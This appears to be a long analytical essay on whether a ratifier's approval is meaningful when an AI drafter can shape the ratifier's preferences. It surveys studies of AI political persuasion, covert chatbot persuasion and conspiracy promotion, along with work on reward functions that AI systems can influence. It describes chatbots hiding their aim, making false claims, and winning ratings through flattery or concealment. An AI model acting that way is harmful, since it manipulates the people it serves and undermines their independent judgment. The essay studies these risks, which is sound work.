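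*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger project led by Kobi Hackenburg, tested 19 language models on 707 British political issues with nearly 77,000 people. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single message from the same model, and 36 to 42 percent of its effect remained after a month. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model to persuade mattered more. Vargiu and Nai report that a model combining every successful technique could move opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who disagreed at the start. The same techniques made the model's claims less accurate.

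### AI against debate champions and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. They analyzed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In the experiments on opinions, each participant rated a British policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a human or an AI that argued for one side, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

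The human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours practicing against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
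|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

One result comes close to measuring how much approval depends on the drafter. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to different groups of humans. The overall difference was 16.5 percentage points. Since the policies were the same, the final answers of at least 16 percent of opponents depended on whether a human or an AI had made the case.

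Approving a proposal is an act, though, and opinions predict actions imperfectly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, studied behavior such as signing petitions. Its results suggest that the conversations that change opinions most may not be the ones that change behavior most. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also gave people a £1 bonus and asked how much of it they would give to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

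Most of the effect on opinions had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. A drafter that can call a vote soon after making its case therefore has a large advantage over one that must wait until the following year.

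#### Why the AI won

The AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and limited it to messages of human length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The debaters argued by typing, so a canvasser might do better in person.

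Speed let the AI make about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, stopping the chatbot from using facts cut its effect by more than half, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

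This seems to conflict with the letters, where extra arguments had no visible effect. But a chatbot can respond to a person's particular objection, and someone in a paid conversation has to read the reply, while many constituents probably never reached the third paragraph of the legislator's letter.

### Hiding the aim

In most of these experiments, people had a conversation specifically about the policy. A chatbot could instead argue for a position during everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these also had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change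 their minds.

| Treatment | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | Equivalent on a two-option policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The best evidence so far on whether a chatbot can quietly change its users' politics suggests that the effect is very small. It comes from a large randomized experiment that lasted two months, whereas most studies of AI persuasion cover a single sitting. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation.

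The two treatments differed in more than openness, so the result doesn't show that hiding an argument's purpose makes the argument weaker. The covert chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up and then argue in passing, while the open one had the person's full attention for a whole conversation.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults each discussed a policy with the same persuasive chatbot, and only what they were told about it varied. Without any disclosure, the chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated made no real difference (13.1 points), since nearly everyone had realized they were talking to an AI. But when people could read the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would take and that it should hide its goal, the shift fell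 to 6.3 points.

A drafter can therefore gain a lot by hiding its aim while discussing its proposal, but little if hiding it means the proposal rarely comes up. Arguing openly reduces the drafter's influence, though in this experiment it kept about half.

People who had read the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. Broockman and Butler's legislators did not face this reaction. The readers may have objected mainly to the order to conceal the goal, whereas the legislators had signed their letters and said plainly what they wanted.

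Covert influence can also be much stronger. In one sitting, Jakesch and colleagues' slanted autocomplete moved opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, roughly six times as much as eight weeks of covert argument did in Velez and colleagues' experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that secretly promoted certain titles. This had a large effect on their choices. Few people have firm views about an e-book they haven't read, and the chatbot reached them while they were deciding.

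#### Why a ratifier is easier to reach than a voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, first receiving a message and then accepting it. Chatbots are good at getting people to accept a message, but most voters have no reason to spend 14 minutes discussing pension policy with one. This may be why *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that the large effects in experiments have carried over to real politics.

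That reassurance applies less to a ratifier who works with an AI drafter. An official who must approve a regulation has to read about it, and the system that wrote it is the obvious one to ask. The official starts the conversation, pays attention and decides soon afterwards, perhaps before the effect starts to fade. In these respects the official is more like the participants who had one openly persuasive conversation than those who used the covert chatbot for eight weeks.

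An AI drafter's influence then depends largely on whether it is trying to win approval. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models clearly shifted people's views when researchers instructed the models to argue for a side, but had no significant effect when they only gave information. A drafter that only answers questions about its text may barely change the ratifier's preference. But the Habermas Machine's developers trained it to win endorsements, and rewarding a drafting system for approved drafts would give it an incentive to argue for them.

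### When persuasion gives better reasons

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By this standard, the evidence that chatbots persuade mainly through facts is encouraging. If a Massachusetts voter changes sides because the chatbot told them something true and relevant about psychedelics, their approval depends on the drafter but does not result from manipulation.

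Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. How often a persuader said something false was almost unrelated to whether people thought it had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). A 14-minute conversation with 37 claims gives people about 23 seconds per claim, including the time it takes to reply, so they can't check much.

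Accuracy also varied between AI models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, most of the chatbots' claims were true, but those promoting right-leaning candidates made more false ones, even though the researchers had told all the chatbots to stick to facts. The same 13-point shift could therefore mean that people mostly learned facts from one model but were largely misled by another, and they would be poor judges of which had happened.

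Conspiracy theories provide a clearer test, because people who come to believe a false one have been misled. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards than people who heard the case against it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies.

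Requiring drafters' chatbots to tell the truth would therefore help, but drafters could still choose which truths the chatbots mention. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes a warning that accurate claims "can still mislead by omission." A rational ratifier in Kim and colleagues' model takes into account that the drafter selects the evidence, but someone who thinks the chatbot is a neutral guide won't.

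Evidence from an advocate deserves less weight than the same evidence from a neutral source, because the advocate would have left out anything unhelpful. If the people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study who read the chatbot's instructions discounted its claims by about the right amount, then the half of the original shift that disappeared came from mistaking an advocate for a neutral source. Approval won that way would be manufactured even if every claim were true. But these people may have discounted too much. They rated the chatbot as colder and argued back more, and some may have dismissed good points because they resented the attempt to persuade them.

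How quickly an effect fades also doesn't show whether the drafter gave good reasons. People forget true facts as well as false ones, and a voter who was right to change sides in the spring may have forgotten why by winter.

### When someone argues the other side

Almost everyone in these experiments heard from only one advocate. Broockman and Butler warn that competing messages might change their results. Vargiu and Nai make the same point about chatbots in real campaigns, where people also hear from rivals and can choose whom to ignore.

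Costello and colleagues provide the closest evidence of what an opponent can do. They found that when an AI had raised people's belief in a conspiracy, corrections reversed the increase. This is encouraging for ballot measures, where the other side will usually look for a false claim to expose, although a correction has to reach the people who heard the claim.

An opponent can also attack the advocate's credibility. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions about economics when they believed it was politically biased. ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists, so the perceived bias made people less likely to accept claims that were probably right. A ratifier who hears from both sides may likewise be less likely to accept true claims as well as false ones.

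The net effect on voters depends largely on how evenly matched the two sides are. If opposing effects canceled out, a voter who talked to an AI on one side and an elite debater on the other would end up about 5 points closer to the AI's side, whatever the merits of the proposal. Two equally capable AIs on opposite sides would leave the average voter roughly where they started. These experiments didn't test whether effects cancel out in this way, or whether the side with the better case has an advantage when each side can answer the other.

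Even equal access to AI may not make the sides equal. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models could favor one side by deciding which positions their systems will argue for. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that models already differ in how well they persuade, with Claude models the most persuasive of the seven tested and Grok the least. An official who approves drafts in private hears no opposing case unless someone provides one, and a second chatbot may argue that case weakly if it runs on the same model as the drafter.

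## Which preferences should approval be checked against?

The experiments on writing assistants and chatbots can show that a drafter changed someone's mind. Whether the drafter should have served the old preference, the new one or perhaps neither is a separate judgment. Political theorists have long argued about this, and AI researchers have more recently faced the same problem.

### The constituency paradox

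Suppose tenants across a city have separate complaints about damp, rising rents and short leases. A politician campaigns for "renters' rights," and the tenants begin to see themselves as a group with a common demand. The politician then votes for what the tenants want, but helped to form those wishes.

Disch (2012), in *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*, argues that legislators normally help to create the interests they claim only to represent, so their responding to those interests cannot by itself show that representation is democratic. For Disch, the deepest fault of American democracy is that it helps wealthy interests to form and find expression while working against mobilization by Americans who want less inequality. Disch considers this a deeper fault than responding too much to the wealthy. A study that compared laws with opinion polls could miss it, because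 polls cannot measure demands that people have not yet formed.

Druckman (2013), in *Pathologies of Studying Public Opinion, Political Communication, and Democratic Responsiveness*, finds the same difficulty in two bodies of research that have largely ignored each other. Scholars of responsiveness check whether governments do what the public wants and take the public's preferences as given. Scholars of public opinion have shown for decades that politicians, news media and events shape those preferences. If both are right, a government that follows the polls may be following its own earlier messages. Druckman also cites evidence that individual errors often don't cancel out across a large population, contrary to what some scholars of responsiveness reply. A drafter's influence is especially unlikely to cancel out because it pushes everyone toward the same proposal.

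### What the ratifier wanted before

The obvious remedy is to check approval against the baseline preference, which is what the ratifier wanted before the drafting began, because the drafter cannot have shaped it. This also respects people as they are. *The Two Cultures of Democratic Theory* (2015) reports that almost all political theorists reject pure responsiveness as the measure of democracy. But it argues that they should learn from their empirical colleagues to give more respect to citizens' existing opinions, even if those opinions formed under imperfect conditions.

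But a drafter held to the baseline could never benefit from teaching anyone anything. The voter who learns about the leaking roof would count as a victim of influence. In the 2022 Democracy Paradox interview *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership*, Disch describes a tension between two things people want from their representatives. They want control, though a representative they fully control is only a delegate, and they want creativity, which may bring out wishes they had never imagined.

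The baseline preference can also be a product of earlier influence. Druckman describes a month-long experiment on health-care reform in which people first read one argument, chosen at random, for or against universal coverage. At the end of the month, they all read an argument for the other side. People who had seen nothing more in between adopted its view. Two other groups rejected it. One had seen the first argument again in the second and third weeks, and the other had chosen their own reading in those weeks and picked material that agreed with the first argument. These two groups would have held the opposite opinion just as firmly if they had started with the other argument. A survey of them in the third week would have recorded a firm baseline that the experimenters had created.

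### What the ratifier wants afterwards

People often can't judge a policy until they have lived with it, and they usually know more afterwards. Someone who dreaded a smoking ban and now enjoys smoke-free restaurants seems a better judge of the ban than they were a year earlier.

This standard, however, favors whichever drafter changes people most thoroughly. In the earlier example where the drafter moves the ratifier's ideal all the way to its own, the ratifier is completely satisfied with the decision afterward. People may also defend a decision because it is now theirs. The ratifier's answer also depends on when they are asked. Most of the effect of Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasive AI had worn off some ten months later, so a ratifier could endorse a decision in the first week and regret it by the end of the year.

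### What the ratifier would want with full information

A third possibility is to check approval against what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Druckman cites Page and Shapiro's work as a leading example. This standard distinguishes the honest superintendent from the dishonest one, because full information would include the leaking roof and exclude the lie about it. It also gives a definite answer in Kim and colleagues' model, where the ratifier has a true ideal that complete evidence would reveal.

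Real voters are harder to judge this way, and Druckman gives four reasons. Most people are far from well informed. A representative democracy may not need them to be, since people elect representatives partly to avoid studying every issue. Shortcuts such as endorsements may lead people to the choice they would have made with more knowledge, though they can also mislead. Finally, researchers have no agreed way to measure political knowledge, and results differ greatly between open and multiple-choice questions.

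Constructed preferences also pose a problem. The gamblers in Las Vegas reversed their preferences even with the odds and prizes in front of them. If more facts would not have settled which bet they preferred, full information is no help in judging a drafter who picked the form of the question.

### Whether the drafter educated or manipulated

Another approach is to look at how the preference formed. In *Rethinking Representation*, Mansbridge (2003) considers representatives who aim to please voters at the next election instead of keeping the promises they made at the last one. Between elections, they have time and a motive to change voters' minds. Mansbridge judges such representation by the quality of communication across the whole political system, and by whether representatives educate voters or manipulate them. According to *Constituency Deliberation* (2015), deliberative theorists use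 a distinction of this kind to try to get around the constituency paradox.

This standard comes closest to the idea of manufactured agreement, because it lets a drafter change people's minds only by giving them better reasons. But it is hard to apply. Druckman describes manipulation as moving people's preferences against their interests, so an observer has to know those interests to recognize it. The best-known definition of interests is what people would want with full information, which brings back the problems of the full-information standard.

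Disch (2011) raises a different objection in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*. She argues that people form coherent preferences through the messages politicians use to compete with one another. A candidate who explains a pension plan clearly to win votes is both teaching and acting strategically. A test that accepted honest teaching and rejected self-interested strategy would reject much of ordinary politics.

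### Whether people can fight back

Disch would instead judge a system of representation by how far it encourages the people it represents to object, which she calls its reflexivity. A reflexive system brings out objections people already have and others they haven't yet put into words. It also sets parties, media and advocacy groups against one another, so that citizens don't passively absorb one side's message.

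This approach avoids having to find a preference that no one has influenced. It isn't undemocratic for an official to stir up a demand if others can stir up the opposite one, but an official who keeps quiet about a harmful clause fails the test even if every poll shows support. The approach also fits the evidence from Fresno, where wording had no clear effect on the measure that both sides had fought over.

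People can still approve something because of a lie after a lively conflict, though, and a ratifier who works alone with an AI has no rival parties to listen to. It may also be unclear who should object. Druckman points out that people will always dispute who is affected by a policy, and that the answer depends partly on how someone frames it. *Two Concepts of Constituency* finds shortcomings in Disch's standard and proposes assigning voters permanently to random constituencies, each with five representatives, to encourage discussion of the national interest and help minorities win seats.

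Druckman proposes combining Disch's idea with attention to how hard people think. He argues that scholars should stop grading the content of opinions and ask whether people were trying to get the answer right. Psychologists can encourage this effort by telling people that they will have to justify their opinions. Expecting to justify an opinion seems to matter more than actually justifying it, and it makes people less likely to dismiss arguments against their existing views. Outside the laboratory, people may make a similar effort when a policy affects their income or when they expect to discuss it with others. Druckman would then ask whether political communication helps people affected by a policy recognize that it affects them and act accordingly.

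The choice blindness experiments aren't evidence against this, because participants gave reasons only after they had seemingly made up their minds. But an official who studies a draft carefully, using only the drafter's summary of the research, still lacks any evidence the summary leaves out, and may reach the drafter's conclusion with more confidence.

### The same choice for AI systems

Developers who train an AI system to satisfy people also have to decide which of those people's preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. If its developers had trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her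 worries about her health works better than nagging her. Alice would end up content with a result that would horrify her earlier self.

To analyze such cases, Carroll and colleagues let θ stand for everything about a person that affects their judgments, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ. The person's reward function, *R*, gives each step a score that depends on θ, and the total over *H* steps is

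*R*(step 1, θ) + *R*(step 2, θ) + … + *R*(step *H*, θ).

Someone has to choose which preferences, θ, to use in each term. In one example, the AI can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Each showing scores −100 under Bob's original preferences and +100 under his preferences as a believer.

If Bob's current self judges each step, three showings score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI does best by converting him. If his final self judges everything, even a single showing raises the score, because it turns Bob into someone who approves of it. If his original self judges everything, the AI leaves him alone. But under the same rule, if Bob had started as a believer, the AI would keep him one and would convert him back if he changed his mind.

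Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment and find a problem with each.

| Definition | Whose preferences count | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts Bob, since his later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Lets the AI create a judge who approves |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in old preferences, or pursues them at the expense of the later self |
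| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each moment without the AI | Gives up on improving preferences, and can still permit unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Blocks helpful influence, and in most of the examples allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Permits influence with a quick payoff, such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
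| Privileged reward | One set that someone has judged correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person for the worse |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Initial reward can fail even when nobody's preferences need improving. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Once he became one, he would hate the life. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he then scores every step at −10.

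Their own proposal is ParetoUD ("UD" for "unambiguously desirable"). The AI may follow a plan only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. Bob's two selves disagree completely, so the AI can only leave him alone. The same rule could stop a tutor from teaching a reluctant student to love mathematics, if the student's present self would rate the lessons as worse than nothing.

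The eight definitions fail for related reasons. If the score depends on preferences the AI can change, the AI may gain by changing them. Fixing the preferences in advance removes that incentive, but the AI may still change people while pursuing its goal, as it does with Derek. Banning influence, or giving every possible self a veto, prevents these harms but also rules out much of what people want from teachers and therapists.

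More precise mathematics would not solve this. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome. The scores could be identical if the AI had instead given Bob piano lessons that he hated at first and later loved. Whether the influence was good depends on facts about conspiracy theories and piano lessons that the scores leave out.

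The veto test is closest to final reward, since the ratifier judges the proposal after the drafter has influenced them. According to Carroll and colleagues, the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is also closest to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. An AI can therefore earn a high rating by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information, as well as by being useful.

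### Setting limits on how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD is too cautious to be useful, because doing nothing always passes. They regard influence as normal and unavoidable, and propose that developers govern how it happens. An AI would try to improve people's well-being within five limits:

- It should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
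- The person should endorse what happened when looking back.
- It should not move preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- It should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

The second limit shares the weakness of final reward, because a person the AI has thoroughly changed will endorse the change. The other limits are meant to catch such cases. The fourth is particularly useful against a persuasive drafter because it concerns what people end up believing, so a chatbot that misled someone using only true statements would violate it.

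The limit on influence applies to the gap between a person's expected preferences under the AI and those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a student, lessons from a human tutor. It caps both the gap at each step and the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose a voter's ideal level of school spending would have stayed at 0.30, but an AI moves it to 0.35, 0.40 and then 0.45. The gaps are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, for a total of 0.30. If the cap on the total were 0.25, the AI would exceed it at the third step.

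Under this way of counting, a shift of 0.1 that lasts ten steps uses 1.0 of the total, while a shift of 0.5 that disappears after one step uses only 0.5. Oddly, a lesson someone remembers for years could therefore count as more influence than a brief panic, although the cap on each step might still stop the panic.

Kanwal and Tran don't say how large the caps should be, and they accept that different baselines reflect different values. A baseline of no intervention can protect people from manipulation, but it works poorly for someone with an addiction, whose preferences may get worse without intervention. Their proposal lets developers measure more than approval, but someone still has to decide which changes in preferences count as improvements.

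### One vote, several verdicts

Suppose a city's transport office wants to close a shopping street to cars, and 100 residents vote on the plan. Before the campaign, 40 are in favor. The office's own study predicts that the closure will halve injuries and leave shop sales unchanged. The office barely mentions the injuries and tells residents sales will rise by 20 percent. Shopkeepers and drivers dispute this at crowded public meetings, but 22 residents believe the office and change sides, so the plan passes with 62 votes. If everyone had read and understood the study, 55 would have voted yes. A year later, 70 are glad the street is closed.

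| Standard | Deciding fact | Verdict on the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferences | Only 40 wanted the closure | Against |
| Later preferences | 70 are glad of it | For |
| Full information | 55 would have voted yes | For |
| Educative influence | A false claim won the deciding votes | Against |
| Openness to conflict | Those affected knew about the plan and fought over it | For |
| ParetoUD, applied to the majority's preferences | The original majority preferred to keep the street open to cars | Against |
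| Kanwal and Tran's limit on false beliefs | The campaign left people with a false belief about sales | Against |

The 22 new votes are manufactured agreement, yet most residents would have chosen the policy if they had known the facts. The policy therefore passes the full-information standard, but the way the office won approval for it fails the educative standard. Both judgments seem right, because the first is about the policy and the second is about how the office treated the voters.

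Suppose the closure also diverts a bus away from a housing estate, and the people there find out only when the bus stops coming. The plan now fails Disch's test because some of those affected never had a chance to object. The earlier preferences are unchanged, and if the estate is small, a majority may still be glad of the closure a year later.

### What approval can still show

Even when a drafter shapes the ratifier's preferences, approval is still some evidence that a proposal is good, unless the drafter can win approval for bad proposals as often as for good ones. Suppose a ratifier thinks a drafter is equally likely to be faithful or self-serving. Neither kind of drafter knows exactly what the ratifier will accept, and a faithful one wins approval 95 percent of the time.

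| Self-serving drafter's approval rate | Chance the drafter is faithful, after approval | Chance the drafter is faithful, after rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no influence on preferences) | 66% | 9% |
| 90% (strong influence) | 51% | 33% |
| 95% (influence makes up the whole difference) | 50% | 50% |

When the drafter strongly influences the ratifier's preferences, the ratifier learns almost nothing from an approval, but a rejection is still informative because the drafter failed despite its advantage. The veto also blocks any proposal that the drafter can't persuade the ratifier to accept. Even if a vote is a poor guide to what voters wanted beforehand, it can give an official the legal authority to act and make clear who is responsible for the decision.

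Because of this circularity, approval can't be the only evidence that a drafter serves the ratifier, but it can be one piece of evidence among several. The baseline preference is the best place to start because it is the only one the drafter had no part in forming, provided that someone recorded it early enough. It shouldn't always decide the matter, though. If the ratifier approves something they previously opposed, the drafter should be able to point to what changed their mind, and a real problem such as a leaking roof is a good reason.

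## What the cases share, and how independent agreement could be tested

If approval is only one piece of evidence, it helps to know when it is weakest and what could supplement it. The table compares the main cases. Their effects are measured in different units, such as shares of voters and points on an opinion scale, so a larger number doesn't always mean more influence.

| Case | Route | Size of effect | Did people notice? | How long it lasted | Rival voice? |
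|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' model | Evidence the drafter chose | Approval rises from never to 2 in 3 | Yes, by assumption | One vote | No |
| Hobolt's euro question | Framing | 8 points more support | Not measured | Not measured | No |
| Fresno County's ballots | Framing | Clear only for the obscure measure | Not measured | One vote | Yes, on the famous measure |
| Puerto Rico, 1998 | Option construction | Commonwealth fell from 826,326 votes to 993 | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
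| Strandberg and colleagues, first experiment | False record of people's own answers | 13 points on a 100-point scale | About half the time | 5 points left after a week | No |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Suggested text | "Social media is good" rose from 35% to 45% | Rarely | Not measured | No |
| The Habermas Machine | Statements selected for endorsement | Gap between agreement and disagreement grew 6 to 9 points | Few felt pressure | Not measured | Members' own critiques |
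| Legislators' letters | Persuasion | 6.5 points more agreement | Yes, legislators signed them | Measured within a week | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues' AI | Persuasion | 13 points on a 100-point scale | They knew it was arguing, but missed false claims | 2 points left after ten months | No |
| Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot | Persuasion | About 1 point | The chatbot hid its aim | Measured over eight weeks | Whatever people heard in daily life |

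### Weak views, rivals and time

Drafters generally have the most influence over people who haven't made up their minds. Undecided people accounted for nearly all the change after Hobolt's warning about the Lisbon Treaty. The Journalist's Resource describes an experiment by Hastings and Cann in which the title of a marriage measure also seemed to matter most to people who were uncertain about the issue. About 39 percent voted for the measure when the title referred to eliminating rights, and slightly more than 50 percent when it referred to protecting marriage.

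As in the choice blindness experiments, a firm view on the particular question helps more than a general interest in politics. Strandberg and colleagues found that people who did better on a short test of analytical thinking also caught more switches. But in Hall and colleagues' election study, people who called themselves certain of their political views missed as many as anyone else. About half of those whose voting intention stayed the same attributed this to their ideology or past votes. It seems that loyalty kept them from changing their vote but didn't help them notice the switches.

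There are exceptions. Chatbots also changed ratings of well-known candidates in Canada and Poland, and marriage was a familiar subject to the people in Hastings and Cann's experiment.

Influence also tends to be smaller when someone argues the other side or supplies missing information. In *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*, wording had a clear effect only on the measure that received little campaigning. *Ballot Initiative Experiment*, by Berwood Yost, who runs polls at Franklin & Marshall College, reports a similar result without a campaign. In a 2021 test of a Pennsylvania question about letting legislators end a governor's disaster declaration, 25 percent said yes to the official wording and 42 percent to a plainer version. When people also read background information, the figures were 37 and 42 percent, so the gap fell from 17 points to 5.

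The table can't show how much of this protection comes from rivals, because Fresno and Puerto Rico had real votes and months of publicity as well as opposing campaigns. Rivals can also fail. The Massachusetts judges doubted that a campaign could correct a false official summary, and Puerto Rico's Popular Democrats could tell voters what was missing from the ballot but couldn't add it.

Noticing the influence protects people less than one might expect. Voters moved toward the positions of legislators who had openly signed their letters, and neither warning people about a slanted autocomplete nor showing them a chatbot's instructions stopped the AI from influencing them. The clearest resistance came in Puerto Rico, where a party told voters specifically what it objected to and the ballot included a way to refuse.

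Most of the researchers measured opinions only once, often within minutes. Those who measured again usually found that most of the effect had worn off. But even a temporary effect matters if people vote before it fades, because the resulting law stays in force.

### Comparing two wordings

Suppose a proposal passes with 53 percent of the vote. Some of the voters who approved it would have done so under any description, while others did so only because of the one they read. Goldin and Reck (2018) show in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* how to estimate the size of each group, even if each voter reads only one description.

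Researchers give each person one of two wordings at random. Let *H* be the approval rate under the more favorable wording and *L* the rate under the other. Assume for now that the favorable wording can push people only toward approval. Anyone who approves under the less favorable wording would then also approve under the favorable one, so a share *L* approves either way. Anyone who rejects under the favorable wording would also reject under the other, so a share 1 − *H* rejects either way. The remaining *H* − *L* follow the wording. Among people whose answer doesn't depend on the wording, the share who approve is

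*L* / (*L* + 1 − *H*).

These invented results show why the split matters.

| Approval, favorable wording | Approval, other wording | Approve either way | Reject either way | Follow the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 50% | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| 53% | 47% | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 53% | 53% | 53% | 47% | 0% |

The favorable wording raises approval from a tie at 50 percent to a comfortable win at 58 percent. But firm approvers still outnumber firm rejecters by 50 to 42, so they make up 54 percent of the people with a firm answer.

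When approval is 53 percent under one wording and 47 percent under the other, firm supporters and firm opponents are equal in number, and the remaining 6 percent decide the result. The wording sways fewer people than in the first example, but it matters more here because whoever chooses it determines which side wins.

A vote under the favorable wording alone would produce 53 percent in both the second and third rows, so the case where the wording decides the result and the case where it has no effect can't be told apart from the count. A larger majority doesn't solve the problem. An approval rate of 58 percent could consist of 50 percent who approve under either wording and 8 percent who follow the wording. It could also consist of 45 and 13 percent, and then the proposal would lose under the other wording.

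Close cases also require large samples. If 500 people read each wording, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, which is as large as the effect in the second row. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 4,800 people per wording.

### What the method assumes

Goldin and Reck need four assumptions to treat the firm answers as people's preferences:

- The wording doesn't change which option people prefer.
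- The people who read one wording are comparable to those who read the other, as they should be if chance decides who reads which.
- People who would choose the same option under both wordings prefer that option.
- The wording moves everyone it affects in the same direction.

The first assumption is the hardest to accept when a drafter may be shaping preferences. Goldin and Reck point out that someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't showing a framing effect, because the season changes what they want. If one version of a school budget mentions the leaking roof and the other doesn't, the wording may likewise change what voters want by giving them information. The split of 50, 42 and 8 percent would still correctly count whose answers depend on the wording, but it would no longer show what people wanted before they read anything, or whether the wording gave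 the 8 percent a good reason to approve.

The third assumption fails if both wordings contain the same mistake. In 1998, Puerto Rico's official description of statehood didn't mention federal income tax. If researchers had compared it with another version that also left out the tax, voters misled by the omission could have approved both, and the method would have counted them as firm supporters.

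The fourth can fail because a phrase that attracts one voter may annoy another. In *AAPOR 2022 Ballot Measure Status Quo Bias Survey Experiments* (Robinson and Warshaw 2023), reminders of the status quo did not always move opinion in the predicted direction. In the first example, the totals would still be 58 and 50 percent if 45 percent of people approved either way, 37 percent rejected either way, 13 percent approved only under the supposedly more favorable wording and 5 percent approved only under the other.

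Goldin and Reck prove that ignoring such people makes the division among firm answers look closer than it is. Here, firm approvers make up 55 percent of those with a firm answer, not 54 percent. The effect is much larger when estimating what everyone prefers. Under the fourth assumption, between 50 and 58 percent of the whole group prefer approval, but without it the same results are consistent with anything from 8 to 100 percent. A majority could even approve under both wordings while a majority preferred to reject.

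#### What the people who follow the wording want

Goldin and Reck apply the method to a company that changed how its employees joined a pension plan. When new employees had to sign up, 49.1 percent joined, compared with 85.9 percent when the company enrolled them unless they opted out. If the assumptions hold, 63.2 percent of employees would have made the same choice under either rule, and 77.7 percent of these wanted the pension.

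That figure probably overstates how many of all employees wanted to join. In groups where fewer people followed the default, a larger share of those with a firm choice wanted to join, which suggests that people who followed the default were less keen. People who give firm answers on a ballot measure may be just as unrepresentative of everyone else.

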